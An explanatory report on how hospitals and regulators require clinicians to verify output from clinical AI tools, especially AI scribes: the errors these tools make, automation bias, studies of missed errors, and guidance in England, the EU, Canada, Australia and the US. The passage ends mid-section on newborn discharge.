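# How Clinicians Adopt Verification Requirements for Clinical AI Tools

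## What clinicians are asked to verify, and why checking can fail

Clinical AI tools are programs that draft, summarise or interpret medical information for the people who treat patients. Hospitals and practices use them to write consultation notes, answer patients' messages, condense long records, suggest diagnoses and read scans. Most hospitals and practices require a clinician to verify the output, which means checking it against the patient, the record or another source before using or signing it. A verification requirement is a rule, set by an employer, a regulator or the law, that makes this check mandatory.

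### Five kinds of output

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe or ambient voice technology, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Other tools draft replies to patients' portal messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use AI in clinicians' inboxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth University analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, in which the drafts frequently ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

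Summarising tools condense a patient's earlier notes into a paragraph or a page. Decision-support software suggests a diagnosis or warns about a prescription. Image-reading software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, and similar programs interpret electrocardiograms.

How doctors check an AI tool's output depends on the type of output. A doctor who doubts an image reading can look at the image. Doctors can also compare a record summary with its source, but a full comparison means reading the notes that the summary was meant to save them from reading. They can compare a drafted reply with the patient's message and confirm a drug or a date in the record, but deciding whether the advice is sound takes medical judgement. Assessing a diagnostic suggestion also takes medical judgement, since no document contains the answer. The source of a scribe's note is a conversation, which is more fleeting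 than the sources of the other outputs.

### From recording to signed note

In a hypothetical consultation, a 61-year-old man sees his general practitioner because he feels dizzy when he stands up. Two weeks earlier, the practice raised his dose of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, from 2.5 mg to 5 mg.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, divides the process into five steps. A microphone records the conversation. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that labels each speaker. A large language model, which generates text by predicting one word after another, condenses the transcript into a draft note and may also draw on the existing record. The doctor reads, corrects and approves the draft. The approved text then enters the patient's record. The same recording may also be used to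 produce a referral letter or a summary for the patient.

Doctors should verify a draft before sign-off, when they accept it as part of the record. At that point, they may be able to check it against memory, the transcript or audio, the existing record, or the patient. The patient has usually left. Whether the audio and transcript still exist depends on the product. O'Kane and colleagues report that NHS England's guidance recommends automatic deletion where appropriate, which protects privacy but removes the only complete source. The existing record can confirm a long-standing allergy but contains nothing about that day's conversation.

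Doctors therefore check the draft mostly from memory. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can hardly check it during the consultation, because it does not yet exist and the tool is meant to free their attention for the patient. They check it afterwards, sometimes hours later and after several similar consultations. Anyone who reads the signed note later, such as a hospital specialist or a receptionist booking a test, was not in the room and has even less to check it against.

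### Kinds of error

A hallucination is content that nothing in the consultation or record supports. An omission is relevant information that the output leaves out. A reversed negation turns a "no" into a "yes", or the other way round. A wrong drug or dose needs no definition. A lost qualifier is the disappearance of a word such as "probably", so that a guess becomes a finding. The dizzy patient's draft could contain all of them:

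| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The doctor does not examine the chest. | "Heart sounds normal." |
| Omission | The patient mentions a fall in the bathroom last week. | Nothing about a fall |
| Reversed negation | "I haven't had any chest pain." | "Reports chest pain." |
| Wrong drug or dose | The doctor cuts ramipril back to 2.5 mg. | "Continue ramipril 5 mg." |
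| Lost qualifier | "It's probably the tablets." | "Dizziness caused by ramipril." |

Whether a doctor catches the dose error depends on which source they check the draft against. The existing record still lists 5 mg, so it will match the draft.

Researchers have found each of these errors in real tools. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial scribes documented a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists a summary that reported a bedside test for the cause of dizziness as positive when it was negative. In the orthodontic recordings that O'Kane and colleagues discuss, one speech-recognition system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Guo, Hu and colleagues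 (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, quote a scribe draft that had a patient taking "one pump" of an epilepsy drug twice daily, which the clinician corrected to 500 mg. Another clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to".

Some false statements are so plausible that clinicians can detect them only by checking the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. A clinician who checked the full record found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

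Guo and colleagues also found that clinicians make substantive corrections. Across 200 notes by 73 clinicians, most edits concerned clinical facts such as tests, symptoms and medication, and far fewer concerned style. But the sample included only edited notes, so the study can't establish how many drafts went unchanged or how many errors remained. Not every edit corrects an error, since doctors also add specialist detail and rearrange text to their own taste.

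### Why a gap is harder to see than a false statement

To check the sentence "Reports chest pain", the doctor needs only to ask whether it is true. Noticing that the note omits a fall is harder, because the doctor must compare the note with what the patient said and has only memory to rely on. A tidy note, with a heading for every part of the consultation, makes it even less likely that anyone will look for omissions.

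The details that AI scribes omit are often unremarkable. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most frequently left out psychosocial context, normal findings and patient-reported symptoms. *Beyond human ears* notes that a scribe working from sound cannot register body language or visible distress, so even a perfect transcript would not help a doctor find these omissions.

Record summaries show the same pattern. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected free-text comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. Of these comments, 46 were about missing information and five were about hallucination. One physician remarked that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which a source note stated but the summary omitted. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023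 and could take in only a few notes at a time, so the counts are a poor guide to current products. The counts also include only the gaps that the physicians noticed.

The best measurement of the difference comes from a study of AI programs that check scribe notes against transcripts. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for the company Composo, built 500 pairs of notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single error. They measured how often a program scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 equal to chance. Eight versions of the checker reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions hardly helped. Having the program first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped somewhat, but the better of the two methods that did this still flagged only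 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

It is less certain than the literature suggests that human readers have the same weakness. O'Kane and colleagues and Kahl and colleagues both describe omissions as harder to detect, and the reasoning is persuasive, but few direct comparisons have been made in people. It is also unclear which omissions matter, since a good note is shorter than the conversation. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote the corresponding notes by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item.

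### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny to catch its errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine declares a case normal. The article also describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions can apply to a doctor finishing the day's notes in the evening.

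The effect is older than language models. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which radiologists misclassified mammograms at the suggestion of a supposed AI program, and another in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some of those patients received drugs they did not need. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants overlooked prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, interruptions and harder tasks made no difference, so workload is a less secure explanation than reliance on the software. People rely on these tools because they are usually right, and in the same experiment correct alerts dramatically reduced prescribing errors.

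Checking also decays because it rarely finds anything dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in fifty contains a dangerous mistake and that a doctor signs twenty a day. The doctor will see a dangerous draft on average once every two and a half working days, and it will look just like the others. Each careful reading that finds nothing makes the next one seem less necessary. If the supplier reduces the rate to one in five hundred, this effect gets stronger. Fluent prose removes the remaining warning signs, and O'Kane and colleagues expect a polished note with a significant error to receive less scrutiny than a rough one. Preston and colleagues also point to pressure from the business case. When an organisation buys a scribe to save time, its staff have a reason to treat slow review as an obstacle, even if nobody says so.

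Pilots went through a similar change in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots turned them from operators into monitors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recounts that new errors followed, including missed warnings, excessive trust in the automation and the loss of manual skill. The industry responded with redesign, research and training over many years.

Review can still catch serious errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of dictated notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, although that study involved professional transcriptionists, whose job is to correct text. In the emergency department study, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, a single, conspicuous error of the kind that review handles best. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in.

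### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested review under less favourable conditions, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors who, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, came from 13 clinical sites in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply, and edited the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits had removed those errors.

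One faulty draft misspelt a medicine's name. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

The 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 missed any given error, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to Medical Economics, between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Five doctors dealt with the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

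In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations for missed errors besides automation bias and complacency. For example, a doctor who has just read "stomach virus" finds it harder to think of anything else and tends to read the patient's message as agreeing with it. Fox and colleagues, going back to the published study, note that the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This fits poorly with the usual view that omissions are harder to catch. The study had only four faulty drafts, so the comparison can't settle much, but it is a reason not to assume that readers who miss omissions will reliably catch false statements.

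The study was small, the patients were fictitious, and a doctor who knows a family may read a message about their child differently. Since all 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, the study cannot show how many would have misjudged the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing unaided. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if complacency grows with reliability, doctors could well miss a larger share of the errors from a tool that errs less often.

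### Accepting the rule, following it and catching the error

At least 13 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent that draft unedited. So at least four doctors edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

A verification requirement might achieve acceptance, compliance or detection, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. Acceptance means that clinicians regard the rule as reasonable, which a survey can measure. Compliance means that they carry out the check. Editing records and reading times give only weak, indirect evidence of compliance, because a doctor may read a draft closely and find nothing to alter. Detection means that the check finds the error. To measure detection, someone has to know where the errors are, as Biro's team did, either by going back to the source or by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in test outputs.

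Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A doctor can support the rule and still, late in the day, sign a note as checked without reading it, which is nominal compliance. Another can resent the rule and check carefully. A third can accept it, read every line and still miss the fall in the bathroom. An auditor who counted edits in Biro's simulation would have credited those four or more doctors with a review, though the reply would have gone out with the error.

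## Finding out what law and guidance require

A hospital or practice that writes a verification requirement adds to rules it must already follow. Data-protection law requires it to keep accurate records, professional regulators hold clinicians accountable for what they sign, device law covers some of the software, and health services set their own conditions. Few of the bodies that wrote these rules had AI scribes in mind.

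### What 74 official documents have in common

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health services to find out what these bodies ask of anyone adopting an AI scribe. Only 13 deal directly with scribes, including health-service guidance, privacy regulators' checklists, consent scripts, patient leaflets and a testing report. The other 61 cover related subjects such as medical devices and government use of AI, and Atiku used them only where their rules could plausibly apply to a scribe.

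Atiku searched Google for PDFs, went through official websites and followed references from one document to the next, stopping on 10 May 2026. Atiku excluded 62 of the first 100 documents because they did not come from a body with official standing. Further searching added 39 documents, and removing two duplicates and one French text left 74. Atiku then read each document in full and recorded which of 17 topics it addressed, such as draft status, verification and training.

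One person did all the coding, with no second coder to check it. The coding took a lot of judgement, since Atiku initially found 714 cases of a document addressing a topic and rejected 344 of them on a second reading. Readers can check each of the remaining 370 against a published extract, but the quotations are still safer evidence than the counts. Atiku also left out the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners because they advise doctors without regulating them, although doctors may well turn to them first. An analysis of documents can't show whether anyone follows them.

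Official bodies agree that clinicians must check AI text but rarely specify how. They treat the text as a draft until a clinician has reviewed and approved it. Atiku calls this convention the "drafting fiction", by analogy with a legal fiction, and does not mean to accuse anyone of deceit. The convention is useful because hospitals can reassure patients that nothing enters their record unchecked, and regulators know whose signature to look for. But it depends entirely on the clinician's check, and the documents seldom specify whether the clinician should compare the draft with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's own account. Few of the documents on AI scribes state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect the time for it.

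These documents therefore require clinicians to verify AI output, on the assumption that verification will catch errors. The doctors in Biro's simulation would have satisfied a rule worded this way, despite the errors they missed.

### Similar words, different duties

Two official bodies can use almost the same wording and impose very different duties. Atiku distinguishes between documents that only sound alike, documents that require the same task, and documents that also tie that task to a standard with legal or professional consequences.

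Under January 2026 guidance from Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, someone must review AI-generated information for accuracy before it enters the electronic record. Because an AI scribe might save text before anyone has looked at it, the commissioner also asks for software that flags unreviewed content and blocks its disclosure until someone has verified it. In the case of the dizzy patient, the draft with the wrong ramipril dose could stay in the system overnight, but the practice could not send it to a hospital specialist. The block works even if the doctor forgets to check the draft, but it cannot detect whether a doctor who clicked "approve" actually read the note.

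Shared Health Manitoba, a provincial health organisation, tells clinicians to label notes with words such as "Generated by" and the name of the AI scribe. The label warns later readers and helps auditors find the notes, but it does not show whether anyone checked them. Manitoba's medical regulator separately requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record, but neither body gives them a method for doing so.

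The most demanding wording comes from the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, which asks the clinician to confirm that the captured information is "true, accurate, and complete". A doctor can check truth and accuracy sentence by sentence, but completeness is harder to confirm from memory. An organisation that adopts this wording also has to decide what purpose the note must be complete for. The institute is a professional membership body and has no power to discipline anyone.

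The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency, holds the clinician responsible for the quality and accuracy of the scribe's summary. Its examples of possible errors include fabricated diagnoses, treatment steps that the scribe omits or adds, and "medication" turning into "mediation". Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warns its members that "does" can become "does not". Official bodies have described these errors in more detail than they have described the check meant to catch them.

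The South West Healthcare Centre of Digital Excellence, which tested AI scribes for the English health service, found errors in every product's summaries. It also found that accuracy varied over time because suppliers regularly update their algorithms. A verification rule based on one round of testing may therefore not suit the software clinicians are using six months later.

### England

England has some of the most detailed duties for organisations. NHS England first published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* in April 2025 and issued the third version on 29 July 2026, after Atiku's search had closed. An organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who identifies the risks, and complete the documentation for DCB0160, the national safety standard for organisations that deploy health software. The documentation includes a hazard log, which lists the ways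 the tool could cause harm and what the organisation does about each. It also includes a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the tool is safe enough for its intended use, and a plan for monitoring the tool afterwards.

A practice can use the hazard log to make a vague duty to check specific. Suppose the practice enters "wrong dose in the note" as a hazard and "the doctor checks the draft" as the control. A safety officer should then ask how often doctors would catch the error and what source they would check the draft against. Checking against the existing record would not reveal the ramipril error, so the practice would need to reword the control, perhaps to require the doctor to compare every changed dose with the new prescription.

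NHS England also expects users to approve each output before anyone acts on it. Organisations should train staff, audit clinical notes, and collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These duties also apply during pilots, which may last up to four months. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, may look for evidence of training and of a process for reporting problems. NHS England was still developing its template hazard logs and safety cases when it issued the third version, so smaller practices may need help from their integrated care board, the body that plans local NHS services.

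NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026, instructs clinicians to check the notes every time they use a scribe, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and to correct any inaccuracy before filing. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation. Atiku's 13 documents on scribes don't include this guidance, although NHS England published it almost seven weeks before the search closed. This may be because Atiku searched only for PDFs and the guidance is a web page. The guidance improves on the documents Atiku quotes by addressing when to check, but it doesn't overturn Atiku's finding. NHS England doesn't specify what to check the notes against or within how many hours, so a doctor who reviews the morning's notes at seven in the evening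 could still claim to comply.

The same guidance suggests ending letters with a sentence saying that a scribe helped write the letter and that the responsible professional has reviewed it. This gives the reader more information than Manitoba's label. It is also riskier, because a template that adds the sentence automatically may put it on letters the professional never reviewed.

NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Anyone planning an audit should decide whether to keep recordings before the tool goes live, since an auditor without them has little chance of finding omissions. In NHS England's sample wording, the clinician promises the patient that the recording will be deleted after the check, so an organisation that keeps recordings for audit would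 have to change that wording.

Also in July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, decided which scribes are medical devices. According to MHRA (2026), a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. This differs from NHS England's earlier guidance, which, as Atiku quotes it, treated software that summarises consultations as likely to qualify as a device. Under the MHRA's decision, a product is a device if it supports diagnosis or treatment, or if it takes automated action, such as placing orders, without a clinician's review. The agency stresses that clinicians remain responsible for verifying the output.

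The decision makes the local check more important because device law no longer offers a safeguard for an ordinary scribe. The NHS's own safety standards still apply, whether or not a product is classed as a medical device. A month later, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, had found scribes making these mistakes. None of the 27 scribes in use was classed as a medical device.

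techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade body, defends the new line on the ground that most scribes are administrative tools that make no clinical decisions. That is true of the ramipril draft as well, and a hospital doctor who relied on it could still prescribe the wrong dose. techUK acknowledges that NHS trusts remain free to demand device classification as a condition of purchase, so an organisation that wants the extra assurance can ask for it.

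A supplier can also bring a product under medical device regulation by adding a feature. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS trusts and care boards sent jointly with the MHRA, therefore asks for a process to review changes in functionality. Boards should also confirm that users review, validate and approve the output, that staff know the tool's limits, that someone has considered automation bias, and that lines of accountability and incident reporting are clear. Contracts should let the organisation monitor performance, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Boards can use the letter as a checklist, but it does not include protected time for review.

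### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, one of two articles on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or interrupt the system where appropriate.

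Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. Those people need the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A clinician could reasonably argue that "necessary support" includes time to check, and few other official texts support that argument as well. But the Act does not mention minutes or workload, so the hospital has to interpret the requirement.

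Neither article applies to many scribes. Atiku and colleagues explain that a documentation tool is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device that needs certification from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale, and that generating clinical text does not by itself make a tool high-risk. A scribe that only writes up the conversation will probably not be high-risk, but one that also proposes a diagnosis could well be. Dennstädt and colleagues expect most clinical AI tools to be high-risk, but their examples are imaging, decision support and triage.

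The Act's oversight duties will usually cover image-reading software but not AI scribes, even though a scribe's output is harder to check against its source.

Hospitals should also distrust older timetables. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed those duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The later date matters more to hospitals because those products include medical devices.

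Article 4, on AI literacy, applies more widely than the high-risk rules. The original version, which took effect in February 2025, requires any organisation that uses AI, even an ordinary scribe, to take measures to ensure that its staff understand the technology well enough. The European Commission's omnibus proposal would have replaced this duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Organisations should take the wording of Article 4 from the Act as amended, not from a guide written before July 2026. Training clinicians on a scribe is sensible under either version, but inspectors can enforce it only if the duty is binding.

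### The United States

American hospitals have no single national rule on checking AI output, and state laws address it in different ways. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review the records it creates, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Because this condition applies to diagnostic use, it is unclear how far it covers an AI scribe that only writes notes. A Texas hospital would be prudent to apply the same review to diagnostic tools and scribes, since many products now combine the two functions.

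Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a provider that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The provider may leave the disclaimer out if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't require this review, but organisations have a reason to claim it because it exempts them from the disclaimer. In Biro's simulation, a doctor who read the stomach-virus draft and sent it unchanged could have omitted the disclaimer, and the child's parent would have had no indication that software wrote the advice.

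The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. The guidance covers governance, staff training, monitoring and the confidential reporting of safety events. It is voluntary, but a hospital that depends on accreditation has reason to prepare for it, because surveyors may later ask about the same practices.

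In 2026, the federal trend was towards requiring less of suppliers. A rule that took effect in 2024 requires federally certified AI tools to have "model cards", which describe a tool much as a nutrition label describes food. DHI's *What does the tug of war between AI innovation and regulation mean* (2026) reports a proposal, still pending in June 2026, to abolish the cards. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center told DHI that the requirement had been in effect only briefly and that nobody had actively enforced it, so abolishing it may change little in practice. Either way, a hospital that wants to know how a supplier tested its scribe, and on which patients, should require that information in the contract.

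### Who requires what

| Source of the rule | What it asks for | Force | What the organisation must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's health service | Safety officer, safety case, hazard log and monitoring; a clinician checks every output | National safety standard, plus official guidance | Which source to check against, how soon, and what evidence to keep |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Review before text enters the record; software flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure | Regulator's guidance on binding privacy law | What counts as a review |
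| Manitoba's health organisation and medical regulator | A label on generated notes; doctors "verify and validate" | Provincial guidance and professional duty | The method, and whether the label also records the check |
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician confirms that the note is true, accurate and complete | Professional body's advice | What "complete" means |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained overseers with authority and support, for high-risk systems only | Law with fines, from December 2027 or August 2028 | How much time "support" includes, and whether to apply the same standard to ordinary scribes |
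| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who understand AI well enough to use it | Binding on organisations as first enacted; depends on the amended wording | What to teach and how to test it |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis review the records it creates | State law | Whether to extend the rule to tools that only write notes |
| California AB 3030 | A disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages, unless a clinician has read and reviewed them | State law | What a clinician must do before the disclaimer comes off |
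| Joint Commission and CHAI | Governance, training, monitoring and reporting | Voluntary guidance | Nearly all the detail |

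## Setting the standard: what to check, how closely and for how long

An instruction to "review before signing" leaves each clinician to decide what to read, what to compare it with and when to stop. Official documents rarely specify these things, so the hospital or practice has to. To do so sensibly, it first needs to know what mistakes its own AI scribe makes.

### A pilot that counts errors

UC Davis Health, an academic health system in California, measured the errors of its AI scribe before deploying it widely. In a two-month pilot, 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

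The physicians looked for omissions, hallucinations, bias that might lead to unfair treatment, and real information from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or credited to the wrong person. They rated the harm each error could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Entering the ratings took a median of 38 seconds per note.

Omissions appeared in 64 drafts (18%), hallucinations in 41 (11.5%), wrongly included information in 33 (9.3%) and bias in four. Most of these errors were mild or moderate, but in 19 drafts (5.3%) physicians rated at least one error 4 or 5 for severity. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Taylor describes the other 94.7% of drafts as free from significant errors, though only 68% of all drafts raised no concern.

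Anyone citing the study should use the published version. In the abstract of a preprint with the same title, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) reported that "over 80%" of notes were free from significant errors and that 2.5% had serious errors. In the published results, 2.5% is the share with a serious hallucination, so the preprint's figure may leave out other kinds of serious error. A manager who relied on the preprint would expect fewer than half as many notes with serious errors as the published study found.

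The supplier also measured what share of the AI's words physicians changed, although note-by-note figures exist for only 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as drafted. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this variation, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words and family doctors 8.3%. Because the amount of editing is weak evidence of checking, a standard should specify what doctors check and set no target for editing.

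The pilot probably missed some errors. The physicians rated their own notes, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and could not report a missing detail that they had also forgotten. They were also early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Even if every rating was right, 19 cases in 356 are compatible with a true rate from about 3.4% to 8.2%. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a similar self-audit at one medical group, whose clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined every note.

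A practice that repeats the exercise can fix some of these weaknesses with little extra work. It can include every doctor who will use the scribe and keep the transcripts of the sampled consultations so that a second clinician can compare them with the drafts. It should record where in the note each serious error occurs, to help it decide what doctors must check. It should also be wary of a short run of drafts without serious errors, because even if 5% of all drafts contain one, about one in twenty samples of 60 drafts will contain none.

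### Why published error rates differ

Researchers at MedStar Health in Washington found errors in far more notes when they tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real consultations (Biro, 2025, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*). A researcher read the patient's lines, and a resident (a doctor in training) read the physician's and then checked the draft for errors. Of 44 drafts, 31 contained at least one error, and the average was 2.9 per draft.

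Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. AI models searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes.

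| Study | Who looked for errors | What counted | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, 356 notes | The treating physicians, from memory | Errors rated 4 or 5 for harm | 5.3% |
| Taylor, same notes | The same physicians | Any concern | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues, 565 notes | AI models with the transcript | Errors the models could not defensibly reject | 31.3% |
| Biro, 44 notes | Residents who had just read the script aloud | Any error | 70% |
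| Fox and colleagues, 115 of their notes | One of the same AI models | Anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

Much of the spread in the figures comes from what each team counted. Counting every concern, not only the dangerous ones, raises the UC Davis figure sixfold. The evidence also differed, because the MedStar residents had the conversation fresh in their minds, while the UC Davis physicians had usually seen other patients since.

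Fox and colleagues measured how much the reviewer's standard alone matters. They had one of the models judge the same candidate errors in 115 of their notes again, changing only its instructions. The share of notes judged to contain an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

The study's error rate can't be applied directly to a hospital, because the scribes had no patient records to draw on and some notes contained invented names, sexes and dates that a connected system might have avoided. Without those errors, the rate falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. Two clinicians, one of them an author, each checked a sample of the findings. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld all 12. They also accepted all 13 of the candidate errors they saw that had been left out of the strict count, so either that count is too low or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them.

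The studies' results on omissions also seem to conflict. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's at MedStar, but only 23.1% of the findings of Fox and colleagues. The strict instructions explain part of the difference, because the models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but 6.1% of suspected omissions. The results are much closer when counted by note, with omissions in 18% of notes at UC Davis and 15.4% of those from the simulated consultations.

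Error rates look lower still when counted per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a study that found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If such errors occurred independently, a 40-sentence note would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of scribe users reported, based on their impressions, finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation.

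NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate. The buyer should also ask who counted the errors, what they compared the notes with and how serious an error had to be to be counted. To plan doctors' time, a practice needs the rate of serious errors from its own pilot.

### What to compare the draft with

Checking a note against memory requires no extra resources, but Biro warns that doctors find omitted details harder to recall after seeing several more patients. This is a good reason to check each note before the next consultation, or at least by the end of the session.

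A transcript lets the doctor search for a dose or a denied symptom in seconds. Reading all of it would use up much of the time the scribe saves, so the doctor should open it only to check particular facts. The transcript also contains any speech-recognition errors, which the doctor can check only against the audio. If the audio is unclear too, the doctor has to ask the patient again. In one simulated consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A hospital that relied on that record might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

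The existing record is the right source for a name, a date of birth or a long-standing allergy, but checking a dose against it can confirm one that is out of date, as in the dizzy patient's case. The patient is the best source for symptoms and for the medicines they actually take. The doctor can confirm both by reading the main points and the plan back before the patient leaves, which also puts a clear statement of them on the recording.

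Each important fact therefore needs its own source, chosen because it could show the draft to be wrong.

### What a reviewer must know to find an omission

For some documents, no single reviewer has all the necessary knowledge. Atiku and colleagues explored this problem in the discharge of newborns from hospital by analysing 64 public Reddit discussions, most of them about discharge and seven about AI documentation. None described AI drafting a newborn's discharge papers, and nobody verified the posters' accounts, so the study can show what a reviewer would need to know but not how often reviewers fail.

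The posters described many people working over many days to decide whether a patient was ready for home. One case manager, who worked mainly with adults, started on the day of admission and drew on bedside assessments, the chart, and conversations with nurses, therapists, physicians and the family. Another described a checklist that parents received on admission and worked through during the stay, which included feeding milestones and a car seat. A postnatal nurse had explained to parents several times how newborns regulate their temperature, but had not persuaded them.

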